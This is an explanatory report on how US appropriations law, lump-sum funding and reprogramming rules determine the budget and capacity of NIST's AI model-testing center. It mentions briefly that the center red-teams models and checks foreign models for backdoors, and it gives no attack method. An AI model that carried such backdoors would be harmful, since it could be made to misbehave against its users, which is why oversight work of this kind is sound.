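# How budget rules and transfer authority shape the capacity of government AI safety institutes

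## The budget process and the US center that tests AI models

Since 2023, several governments have set up small public bodies to test advanced AI models, mostly for abilities that could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon. The American one is an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has had three names in three years, so this section calls it "the Center."

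Congress funds the Center at about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Federal budget law governs how the Center can use the money.

### The Center

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Congress first funded it in the fiscal year 2024 appropriations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists what NIST planned to fund: experts in evaluating models and in "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), a joint research center, and support for a consortium of outside organizations.

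On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes his complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed center stayed within NIST. It received its third name in autumn 2026, around the time of an executive order on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House unveiled the order on September 29 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

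The job has changed much less than the name, at least since 2025. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" where "AI" used to stand. One small difference is that the 2025 list had the Center working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and the current one has it working with "NIST staff". (Whether a new name requires notice to Congress depends on the rules for reprogramming.)

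Under both lists, the Center signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests of their models' capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. NIST's listed results include joint tests with the British institute and evaluations of two Chinese models with weights that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Center needs developers' cooperation to test American models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

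The Center has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had recently been asked to also report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting does not change the legal route of the Center's funding, which still goes through NIST.

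Congress funds NIST through three accounts, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing. One account pays for manufacturing programs and another for buildings. The third, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), funds the laboratories and the Center.

### One dollar, from law to payment

A dollar of fiscal 2026 money passes through several legal stages before it pays an engineer at the Center. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The president's budget request comes before these stages and has no legal force, so Congress can ignore it. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847.1 million that Congress had provided for 2026.

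In principle, authorization comes first. This is a law that creates a body or program, or sets how much Congress may appropriate for it, without providing any money. The Center had no such law of its own when the House Science Committee took up a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026. The bill would write the Center into law and authorize funding for it, and the committee advanced it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A committee chair can stop a bill at this stage by never scheduling it, a majority in either chamber can vote it down, and a president can veto it. Blocking the bill does not cut off the Center's funding, however. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that lacks an authorization, but the House often waives them, and NIST has a permanent statute of its own. The Center had been receiving money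 for more than two years before the committee voted.

Funding begins with an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount, for a stated time. The House passed the 2026 bill on January 8, the Senate passed it on January 15, and the president signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the official record of *Public Law 119-74* (2026). Either chamber can block the money at this stage, and so can the president, but only by vetoing the whole bill. Congress gave the STRS account $1,249,239,000 "for necessary expenses" of NIST and tied $405,331,366 of that to a list of local projects, which left about $844 million for everything else in the account. The law's paragraph on the account does not mention the Center.

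NIST cannot use the money until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, releases it, a step known as apportionment. OMB usually divides an account by quarter, by project or by both, and it can attach conditions. Apportionment is officially meant to keep agencies from running out of money before the year ends and to make them use it economically, according to *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, wrote with the Treasury, OMB and the Congressional Budget Office. It also lets OMB release money late or hold it in reserve, within limits. GAO explains that the law permits reserves for contingencies and for savings, but the president must propose even those to Congress, as a deferral (a delay) or a rescission (a cancellation), under the Impoundment Control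 Act of 1974.

Next, the agency divides the money OMB has released into allotments. In each allotment, the agency head or a delegate authorizes a subordinate to commit money up to a ceiling, and the allotments together cannot exceed the apportionment. The Center's managers do not have a figure they can use until this step. The Secretary of Commerce and NIST's leadership can keep money from the Center at this stage by allotting it to another laboratory, within any limits Congress has set on such shifts. Raman is currently both director of NIST and acting head of the Center, and so has a role in making this decision and also runs an office affected by it.

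An obligation is a legal commitment to pay. An agency creates one when it signs a contract for cloud computing, or when an employee works a day and earns that day's salary. Many people can prevent an obligation without changing the budget. A director can leave a post vacant, a contracting officer can reject a purchase, and the White House can freeze hiring across the government. Once the obligation exists, the government owes the money and generally has to pay something to back out.

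Payment is the last stage and the least political. A certifying officer checks that the bill is correct and lawful, and a disbursing officer, usually at the Treasury, sends the money. Certifying officers are personally liable for payments they should not have approved, so they have good reason to refuse doubtful ones. They can also ask GAO for a ruling before they pay, according to GAO's *FAQs*.

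Congress controls the money only during the first two stages. After the president signs the appropriation, everyone who handles the money works for the executive branch, and most of the ways to block it attract little public attention. Unlike a failed bill, which leaves a public record of votes, an unfilled post may leave no trace outside the agency.

### Purpose, time and amount

Every appropriation has three legal limits, and an expense must stay within all three. *The Appropriations Law Answer Book* lists the sources of these rules: the appropriations act itself, the laws that create agencies and programs, general spending statutes, and decisions by the courts and the head of GAO.

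Under the limit on purpose, an agency may use an appropriation only for what Congress provided it for. Congress does not have to name each expense, so an agency may buy anything reasonably related to the stated purpose, unless another law forbids the purchase or another appropriation already covers it. An appropriation for the necessary expenses of NIST easily covers testing AI models, as well as research on concrete or atomic clocks. The $405 million for local projects is much more restricted, because Congress fixed the projects and the amounts and barred NIST from transferring the money to any other purpose.

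The time limit governs when an agency may make new obligations. If Congress names no period, the money is available for one fiscal year. Congress can also make it available for two or more years (multi-year money) or set no end date, with the phrase "to remain available until expended" (no-year money). All three types appear within a few pages in the Commerce Department's chapter of the 2026 act.

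| Period | Example from the fiscal 2026 act | Amount | Last day for new obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | Central management of the Commerce Department | $92,500,000 | September 30, 2026 |
| Multi-year | Operations and research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $4,540,392,000 | September 30, 2027 |
| No-year | NIST's STRS account, which pays for the Center | $1,249,239,000 | None |

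One-year money must also meet a genuine need of its own year, so an agency cannot spend what is left in September on the following spring's needs. The money expires when the fiscal year ends. For five more years the agency can use it to pay obligations it had already incurred, but not to take on new ones, and then the Treasury cancels what is left.

If the Center fails to hire an engineer by September 30, the money for the salary does not expire. But that money belongs to the STRS account as a whole, and the lack of an end date does not reserve it for the Center.

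The Antideficiency Act enforces the limit on amount. According to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that tracks apportionments, the act bars officials from committing or spending money before Congress has appropriated it, or more than Congress has appropriated. GAO says the ceilings in apportionments and in an agency's formal subdivisions of them bind officials in the same way. It also says officials who break the act face penalties ranging from discipline to criminal prosecution for a knowing and willful violation.

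Federal managers are cautious about spending because overspending can be illegal. A NIST manager who overspends, even for a good cause, may have broken federal law, whereas a company's research director who does the same may face no serious consequences.

### GAO and its decisions

Disputes about these limits seldom reach a judge and usually go to GAO, which Congress created in 1921 and the Comptroller General leads. GAO mostly conducts audits, but it also issues legal decisions on whether an agency may use, or has lawfully used, a particular appropriation. Typical questions are whether an agency could pay for a given contract from a particular account, or whether it moved money without the notice the law required. Members and committees of Congress, agency heads, and the officers who certify and disburse payments can request a decision. GAO also issues decisions under the Impoundment Control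 Act on whether the executive has withheld money.

These decisions do not bind the executive branch or the courts. The Justice Department has long held that an officer of the legislative branch cannot give orders to executive agencies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive powers to the Comptroller General, because Congress can remove that officer. Judges treat a GAO decision as an expert opinion that they are free to reject.

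Bagenstos (2026), a law professor and former general counsel of OMB, describes the principles of federal spending law as largely the work of GAO and executive branch lawyers, with the courts mostly confirming what they had settled. A GAO decision is therefore often the best available statement of the law, even where nobody can enforce it. *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025) examined how these decisions work between the branches. Brookings, presenting the findings, says that in ordinary times most checking of executive spending happens through political oversight by Congress. So if NIST misused the Center's money, the likely consequence would be a critical GAO decision, angry letters and perhaps tighter wording in the next appropriations act, and a court order would be less likely.

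### What "capacity" means

"Capacity" is vague enough that officials can announce an increase when nothing has been added. For a body that tests AI models, the word is more useful if it covers only four things that an outsider can check.

The most obvious measure of the Center's capacity is its specialist staff, including how many people can design and run a test of, say, a model's ability to find software flaws, and how many of those posts are vacant. Federal employees are only part of the count, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits alongside ordinary federal hiring.

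Those people need computing power and secure facilities. To test a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2, the Center has to run it on machines that it owns, rents or borrows. The results of a test for chemical weapons knowledge should not be stored on an ordinary office network. An outsider can check whether the Center has the contracts, equipment and approved rooms for this work.

The Center cannot simply buy access to unreleased American models. Developers grant it through voluntary agreements, so access depends on which developers have signed, whether they hand over models before release, and how much time and detail they give the testers.

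The ability to persist from year to year is the hardest to see in a single budget. It means that the team, tools and agreements remain in place after a change of fiscal year, director or administration. The Center's record so far is mixed. It lost two directors in four months of 2026, but NIST lists test results or technical guidance published under each of the Center's three names.

Independence and openness also matter, but they are not on the list. An office could have all four items and still not publish its work. ABC News reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, which may have been a decision about how to use its capacity rather than a result of having too little.

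## What the $10 million line legally guarantees

The Center's $10 million comes from the explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, not from the act itself. The appropriations committees publish this statement with the act to explain how they expect agencies to divide the money. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement designates "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for expanding that work through the Center. Read literally, this wording would let NIST give the Center nothing.

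People often omit the words "up to" when they repeat the figure. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money in a letter that described the $10 million as "allocated to" the Center. That may be what Congress hoped for, but an office with a legal claim to $10 million is much safer than one that may receive up to that amount if its parent agency agrees.

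### Two disputes over lump sums

Apart from the local projects and a few small limits, NIST's STRS account is a lump-sum appropriation, meaning the law provides one amount for a broad purpose and does not divide it among offices. Two older disputes, one about fighter jets and the other about clinics for disabled children, settled what an agency may do with such money.

For fiscal 1975, Congress gave the Navy about $3 billion for research and development in a single amount. The act did not mention a new carrier fighter. The conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill, set aside $20 million for one, on the condition that the Navy adapt the design the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different aircraft, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had hoped to build a naval version of the Air Force's F-16, protested to GAO that the Navy was defying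 Congress.

GAO denied the protest in *LTV Aerospace Corporation* (1975). It reasoned that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the statute, Congress is choosing not to bind the agency, and that instructions in a committee report do not create a legal duty. GAO accepted that reports can help interpret a statute's words, but it would not use them to add words that Congress had left out. It also noted that agencies need some room to adjust because prices, wages and needs change after an act passes.

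The second dispute reached the Supreme Court. From 1978 to 1985 the Indian Health Service used its lump-sum appropriations to diagnose and treat disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the program but had never passed a law requiring it. In 1985 the service closed the program to move its staff into a nationwide effort. Some of the children sued and won in two lower courts. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision, does not let courts review how an agency divides a lump sum, as long as the agency pursues purposes its statutes allow. The Court relied partly on GAO's reasoning about the fighter.

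Much like the children's program, the Center is a small unit that no statute requires, and its parent agency pays for it out of a large general account. If NIST spent the $10 million on atomic clocks instead, the Center's staff and the companies it works with would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over the change. NIST would still have to use the money for NIST's purposes. Leaving it unspent would raise the separate question of impoundment.

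### Ceilings, floors and fixed amounts

Congress can use firmer wording, and the 2026 act contains several kinds, as shown in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

The phrases "up to" and "not to exceed" set a ceiling. For example, the paragraph on the STRS account lets NIST spend no more than $5,000 on official receptions. That limit is binding because Congress put it in the act. The act does not specify how much NIST must spend on testing AI models.

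The phrase "not less than" sets a minimum. For example, the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, must use at least $16.4 million of its appropriation to enforce duties on unfairly priced or subsidized imports from China. It may spend more on this, but it cannot use any of the $16.4 million for trade promotion.

Congress can also fix an amount. It gave NIST $175 million that "shall be for" the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. The president's 2026 budget requested nothing for the partnership, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a March slide deck by the heads of NIST's budget and planning offices (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress funded it anyway, and NIST cannot lawfully move that $175 million to a program the administration prefers.

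A separate appropriation is the strongest form of protection. The Marine Mammal Commission received $4.3 million for 2026 and the State Justice Institute $7.64 million, both less than the Center's $10 million ceiling. Each has its own heading in the act, so no larger agency can take its money to cover a shortage elsewhere. Congress can still cut either budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut the Marine Mammal Commission to $1.5 million.

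The legal force of a spending instruction depends on where Congress puts it as well as how it is worded. The committees surely meant "no less than $55,000,000" for AI as a floor, but they put it in the explanatory statement rather than in the statute. Under *LTV Aerospace*, it is therefore not legally binding, just as the $20 million for the Navy's fighter was not.

### Whether the 2026 act makes the statement binding

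In Section 4 of the act, Congress provides that the explanatory statement "shall have the same effect" on the allocation of funds as a joint explanatory statement from a conference committee. This offers a possible argument for the Center, because at first sight it turns the whole statement into law, including the line about the Center.

The Center's $10 million line is almost certainly not legally binding. The House and Senate settled the 2026 bill without a formal conference committee, so no conference report accompanied it. The line appears in the document they issued instead, and Section 4 of the bill gives that document the same status as a conference document. But GAO had already decided in *LTV Aerospace* that instructions in a conference document do not bind an agency unless Congress writes them into the statute.

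The rest of the act supports this reading. In several places Congress writes a table from the explanatory statement into law by reference. The Economic Development Administration must divide $400 million "for the purposes and in the amounts specified in the table". Similar clauses cover about $4.86 billion for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NASA's science missions, and the local projects that pass through NIST. These clauses would have been unnecessary if section 4 already made every figure in the statement binding. Congress wrote no such clause for NIST's laboratories or for the Center.

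The statement can still have an indirect legal effect. For example, Congress requires notice when the Justice Department departs from the amounts in the statement. NIST's reprogramming notice rules may make shifting money slower or more visible, but they don't entitle the Center to any of it.

### The price of ignoring Congress

One could object that this law hardly matters, because an agency that ignores its appropriators has to ask the same people for money a few months later. GAO warned of "strained relations with the Congress" in *LTV Aerospace*, and the Supreme Court wrote of "grave political consequences" in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. Both expected Congress to defend its guidance by political means.

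The committees have scheduled their work around this threat. According to Federal Budget IQ, they told agencies to follow the explanatory statement and to submit spend plans (an agency's account of how it will divide its money) within 45 days of the act becoming law. The plans were supposed to arrive before the committees' hearings and first decisions on 2027 funding, so an agency that had departed from the guidance would have to explain itself while its next budget was at stake. NIST's plan may have been late, since the 45 days ended on March 9 and the timeline that Gates and Szakal presented on March 27 showed the plan under review in the executive branch.

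NIST's behavior gives the objection some support. It planned to use the full $10 million in 2024, and it put the Center's base at $11 million in its 2027 request. These figures show no sign that NIST has used its legal freedom to underfund the Center.

The threat is still weaker for the Center than for many other programs, because of the words "up to". If NIST gave the Center $4 million, the committees could complain, but NIST would have followed the guidance. Their complaint would be stronger if NIST spent less than $55 million on AI as a whole, but NIST can reach that amount through AI research in its other laboratories.

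A budget cut would also be a poor punishment, because the committees would have to take it from the same account that funds the Center, and the officials responsible might not mind. For 2026, the administration requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratories, and Congress provided $843.9 million. An administration that wants a smaller NIST has little reason to fear a cut. Appropriators would do better to move the $10 million figure into the text of the next appropriations act, which would make it legally binding on NIST.

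### The Center's funding year by year

In a letter dated January 5, 2024, four senators from both parties asked appropriators to include the $10 million as "initial funding" for establishing the US AI Safety Institute (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

Congress agreed to the figure but did not add $10 million to NIST's laboratory budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, June 2024) describes the arrangement as permission to "reprogram up to $10M" of the existing laboratory money. The senators had asked for an institute with $10 million, and NIST had to take the money from a total laboratory budget that was shrinking.

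The table below follows the figure from there. Only the third and fourth columns and the 2027 request have amounts for the Center itself. The other amounts are for NIST, its laboratories or its AI work as a whole.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Explanatory statement | NIST's own figure | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Predates the Center | Up to $10 million | $10.0 million | Predates the Center | Predates the Center |
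| 2025 | $47.7 million more for AI at NIST, including the Center | None | $51.0 million for all AI work | NIST at $83.5 million below the request | NIST at the full request |
| 2026 | $707.2 million for all laboratories | Up to $10 million | $11.0 million | $1.28 billion for NIST | $1.6 billion for NIST |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28.0 million for the Center | None yet | Not yet set | $725.4 million for all laboratories | General support for AI research at NIST |

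The 2025 request was the first real attempt to expand the Center. NIST asked for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing, and listed the institute first. The Senate committee agreed to fund NIST's whole request, while the House proposal was $83.5 million lower, according to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* explains that a full-year continuing resolution replaced the regular act, so the two chambers never had to settle the difference. NIST's laboratory total stayed at $857.2 million, and no new explanatory statement guided how NIST divided it.

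For 2026, both chambers rejected the administration's proposed cuts. A House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee approved $1.6 billion, including about $1 billion for the STRS account (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill to support NIST cyber, AI*). The final total of $1.85 billion was higher than either, but $663 million of it was for local projects, and the laboratories received $13.3 million less than the year before.

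Funding for 2027 is still undecided. The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary lists $1.3 billion for NIST but no amount for the Center. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12. In the opening pages of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms, alongside quantum science and weather research. The current stopgap law expires on December 11, and negotiators have yet to settle funding levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

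### Why NIST's figures differ from the ceiling

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the Center's existing base at $11 million, which is $1 million above the maximum that the explanatory statement suggested for 2026. Exceeding that maximum does not break the law because it is only guidance, but the source of the extra $1 million is less clear.

One possible explanation is that NIST may have added $1 million to its AI budget and given it to the Center. Congress recommended at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, and NIST lists $56.0 million for 2026. The extra $1 million matches the amount by which the Center's funding exceeds its ceiling. The match could also be a coincidence, especially since NIST rounds these numbers.

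The wording allows another explanation that also fits the published figures. The statement provides up to $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the Center. If the cap applies only to the expansion, NIST could pay for some of the Center's older work with other AI money and stay within the guidance.

NIST has also published two versions of the 2027 request for the Center. The budget submission adds $16 million to the base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows the Center going from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference is probably an accounting choice. NIST's whole AI line would rise by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million would expand the Center and $947,000 would cover higher costs across all AI work. The slides appear to count both amounts as the Center's.

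None of these figures shows what the Center spent. In 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI as a whole but obligated only $38.2 million, leaving about a quarter uncommitted at the end of the year. The money does not expire, and NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million for AI in 2026, about $14 million more than the new money for that year. The published AI line does not show how much of the delayed spending was the Center's, so the Center's spending in either year could differ considerably from $10 million.

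### Who pays when the Center grows

Because the lump sum is not growing, any increase for the Center has to come from other laboratories' funding. Their losses can be calculated from the 2024 figures in Szakal's slides.

Laboratory funding, which is the STRS account without the local projects, fell from $890.5 million in 2023 to $857.2 million in 2024. If NIST gave the new institute its full $10 million, it had $847.2 million left for the other laboratories, which was $43.3 million (4.9%) less than in 2023. Without the institute, they would have lost $33.3 million (3.7%).

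Some of them probably lost more. NIST also planned to keep 16 areas of work at their 2023 funding levels, in line with the act and its explanatory statement. This increased the pressure on its other work. The 16 areas ranged from quantum science and cybersecurity to pyrrhotite, a mineral that can crack concrete foundations.

The 2027 request repeats the pattern on a larger scale. In 2026 the laboratories have $843.9 million, of which $11.0 million is for the Center and $832.9 million is for the rest. The request would reduce the total to $729.2 million and give the Center $28.0 million. That would leave $701.2 million for the other laboratories, a cut of $131.7 million, or 15.8%. Using the submission's figure of $27 million for the Center, the cut would be 15.7%.

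The AI increase is the only program increase in NIST's request. Quantum science would lose 32% of its cost-adjusted base and biotechnology 35%. The largest cut in dollars, $52.9 million, would go to basic and applied measurement research, the work NIST is best known for. These programs would keep all their posts. The quantum science cut would come mainly from grants, contracts and equipment, so a physicist might keep a job but have much less money for experiments, while the AI program hired.

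This could make the Center unpopular with neighboring laboratories, although it would be responsible for only a small part of their losses. Its $17 million increase accounts for about 13% of the $131.7 million, and the rest comes from the proposed cut to the laboratory total. In 2024 its share was larger, at about 23%. Laboratory directors with shrinking budgets may still blame the Center because its gain is so visible.

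NIST also moves much larger sums for reasons that have little to do with the Center. Between 2025 and 2026, the laboratory total fell by only 1.5%, but funding for core measurement work fell by almost 15%, from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. Quantum science gained $28.0 million, biotechnology $16.3 million and AI $5.0 million. Some of these changes may follow guidance in the explanatory statement, but they show how much funding can shift within an account whose total hardly changes. They also suggest that quantum science competes for more of the money than AI testing does.

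So far this flexibility has helped the Center, allowing NIST to start it in 2024 without a separate appropriation and later raise its base above $10 million. It would also let a new NIST director reverse those decisions just as easily, and the Center has little formal standing to resist. The main table in NIST's budget submission has a line for AI but none for the Center, and neither the current nor the proposed organization chart in that document includes it. The Center's managers depend on the NIST director and the Commerce Department continuing to think that model testing is worth more than another laboratory's use of the money.

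The House bill would make that choice harder. It provides $446 million more for NIST than the president requested, but almost all of the difference is for the manufacturing partnership and local projects. It provides $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the request. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from 2026 at $119 million. If the cut became law and NIST still gave the Center $28.0 million, the other laboratories would lose 16.3% of their 2026 funding. If NIST held the Center at $11.0 million, they would lose 14.2%. NIST could make either choice within the lump sum unless Congress specified an amount for the Center in the act.

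## Reprogramming: moving money and duties within an account

Because Congress funds NIST's laboratories with a lump sum, NIST can move money to or from the Center during the year without a new law. Shifting money from one use to another within the same account is called a reprogramming. For example, NIST could reprogram $1 million from quantum research to the Center, since it pays for both from its STRS account. Taking the money from NIST's construction account would be a transfer, which is a shift between accounts.

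Agencies may reprogram funds as part of managing their money unless a law limits them, according to GAO, whereas they may transfer funds only if a law permits it. Any conditions that Congress attached to the money still apply after the move, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*. NIST therefore cannot reprogram the $405 million set aside for local projects to fund AI testing.

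### Changes that require notice

Under section 505 of the 2026 act, a U.S. agency may not fund any of eight kinds of reprogramming unless it notifies the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days in advance. The rule covers new money, fees, and money left over from earlier years. The last category matters at NIST, where STRS money does not expire and old balances can be large.

| Reprogramming that requires notice | Possible example at the Center |
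|---|---|
| Creates a new program, project or activity | Starting a separate program to test robots |
| Eliminates a program, project or activity | Closing the Center |
| Adds money or staff to a project for which Congress denied or restricted funds | Paying for a test facility that Congress had refused to fund |
| Relocates an office or employees | Moving the staff to another city |
| Reorganizes or renames offices, programs or activities | Merging the Center into another NIST laboratory |
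| Contracts out or privatizes work that federal employees do | Hiring a company to run tests that NIST staff run now |
| Increases a program by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, or cuts its money or staff by 5% | Adding $2 million to the Center's budget |
| Uses general savings to change a program that Congress approved | Spending the salaries of vacant posts on something else |

GAO interpreted two of these words in a pair of 2010 opinions on Constellation, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. Congress had barred NASA from using its exploration money to "create or initiate" a new program or to terminate any part of Constellation. NASA had set up teams that planned possible replacements, asked companies and universities for ideas and, in two cases, opened planning offices. Using dictionary definitions of the verbs, GAO decided that NASA had not created or initiated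 a program, because it had not hired or permanently reassigned anyone, awarded a contract or committed itself to a course of action. NASA had also changed its priorities within Constellation, but GAO decided that it had not terminated any part of the program, since every part still received some money.

On this reading, NIST could spend months planning a replacement for the Center before having to tell Congress. NIST could also shrink the Center to a few people without "eliminating" it, although a cut that deep should require notice under the 5% rule.

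The 5% rule also has a gap, because section 505 does not define NIST's programs or list their budgets. By contrast, the bill text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires NASA to submit a spending plan down to the level of individual projects and activities, and treats later changes above the section 505 thresholds as reprogrammings. In the Constellation case, GAO relied on committee reports and NASA's public budget documents to see how the money was divided. Among the equivalent documents for NIST, the explanatory statement mentions the Center by name, but the main table in the budget submission has a single line for AI. A lawyer could therefore argue either that the Center is a program in its own right or that it is one part of NIST's AI program.

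### Adding $2 million to the Center

Suppose that NIST wants to add $2 million to the Center's $11 million in the middle of the year, to rent more computing power.

If the Center counts as a program, NIST can add up to $500,000 to its budget without notice, because the limit is the smaller of $500,000 and 5% of the program's budget, which is $550,000 for the Center. An extra $2 million is four times the limit and would increase the Center's budget by 18%. If NIST notified the committees on March 2, it could sign the contract on April 1.

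NIST must also check the program that loses the money. Core measurement research has $332 million this year, so losing $2 million would cut it by 0.6%, far below the 5% that requires notice. Losing the same amount would cut a $30 million program by 6.7%, so NIST would have to report it.

The answer can change if the relevant program is the whole $56 million AI line. Moving the $2 million from core measurement research would still increase that line by more than $500,000, so NIST would have to notify Congress. But if NIST took the money from its other AI research, the AI total would stay the same. NIST could then argue that it had not increased or cut any program, and make the change without telling Congress.

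Another way around the rule would be to add $500,000 four times, since each addition would reach the limit without exceeding it. Section 505 does not specify whether such additions should be counted together. In *Budget Issues*, a review of how the Department of Homeland Security moved money for the Federal Air Marshal Service in 2003, GAO recommended that the department monitor small shifts that could together require notice, and the department added this to its budget guidance. That guidance does not apply to NIST, but four identical payments for the same computing contract would be hard to defend as separate decisions.

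### Notice and approval

The committees ask agencies to notify them of reprogrammings and, in effect, to get their approval. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* lists their instructions to agencies, which include submitting all reprogrammings by July, giving 45 days' notice of layoffs and abiding by the committees' decisions on reprogramming requests.

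The committees cannot legally enforce that demand, even if Congress writes it into the act, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had agreed not to deport Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions by itself, and the House did so in 1975. The Court struck down that power, holding that Congress must pass a law to change someone's legal rights or duties, which requires a vote in both chambers and gives the president a chance to veto it.

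If a whole chamber of Congress cannot overrule an executive decision, a committee cannot either. Congress still writes requirements for committee approval into spending laws, and presidents have often said they will treat these as requirements to notify the committees.

A notice requirement does not have this defect. Both chambers passed section 505 and the president signed it, so the condition on the money is a law. The committees receive notice but cannot extend the 30 days or refuse permission, so NIST may go ahead on the 31st day even if both committees object. In *Chadha* the Court distinguished this kind of "report and wait" rule from the veto it struck down.

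During the 30 days, a committee chair can call the Secretary of Commerce, hold a hearing or threaten to write a restriction into the next act. Agencies often give way at this point. Congress could also pass a law to block the change, but 30 days is very little time for that, and the president could veto it.

### Spending before giving notice

A dispute over Secret Service spending in fiscal 2009 shows what happens when an agency skips the notice. The service ran $5.1 million short for protecting presidential candidates and covered the shortfall from another program in the same appropriation, for security at major national events. The law at the time required 15 days' notice of any such reprogramming above $5 million or 10%, whichever was less. The Department of Homeland Security, the service's parent department, notified Congress on June 30, 2009, at least five months after the service had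 committed the money.

GAO's *U.S. Secret Service* (2010) found two violations. The service moved money to protecting candidates without giving the committees the required notice. Under the wording of the law, the money was not "available" for that purpose until the committees had notice, so the service had also committed more than it legally had, which violated the Antideficiency Act. This was a violation even though the appropriation as a whole contained enough money and protecting candidates was a proper use of it.

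The mistake seems to have been partly bureaucratic. In a follow-up review, GAO found that the department had written guidance on notifying Congress, but officials had wrongly decided it did not apply. The department's inspector general criticized the service's chief financial officer in DHS OIG (2011) for not making sure there was enough money to protect the candidates.

Approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does not allow an agency to spend from the wrong appropriation. In another 2010 decision, GAO found that the Election Assistance Commission had done this to pay for grants. The commission pointed out that OMB had apportioned the money and that a conference report supported its position. GAO replied that neither could override the words of the appropriation, and the commission reported an Antideficiency Act violation to Congress and the president.

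Under Section 505, as under the Secret Service's law, money reprogrammed without notice is not "available for obligation or expenditure". NIST would therefore face the same two charges if it made a large reprogramming without notice. However, GAO would have a harder case to make, because Section 505 lacks a clause that the Secret Service's law had. That clause made the dollar amounts in the explanatory statement binding for reprogramming, so it was clear how much the service had for candidates. GAO would have to establish how much the Center was supposed to have before it could decide that NIST had added too much or taken too much away.

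### The launch in 2024

NIST itself described the start of the institute as a reprogramming, in Szakal's June 2024 slides. Judged by the list in section 505, the launch created a new program and gave it far more than $500,000, so on its face it required notice. (Each year's act has its own version of the section, and the thresholds in 2024 need not have been the same as in 2026.)

The 2024 explanatory statement had already allowed up to $10 million for the institute, so the committees that would have received a reprogramming notice had proposed the spending themselves. NIST could reasonably say that it was dividing the money as Congress had approved, and that its slides used "reprogramming" only as an accounting term for taking money from existing laboratories. Sending a formal notice would have been cautious, but the lack of one would be weak grounds for a complaint.

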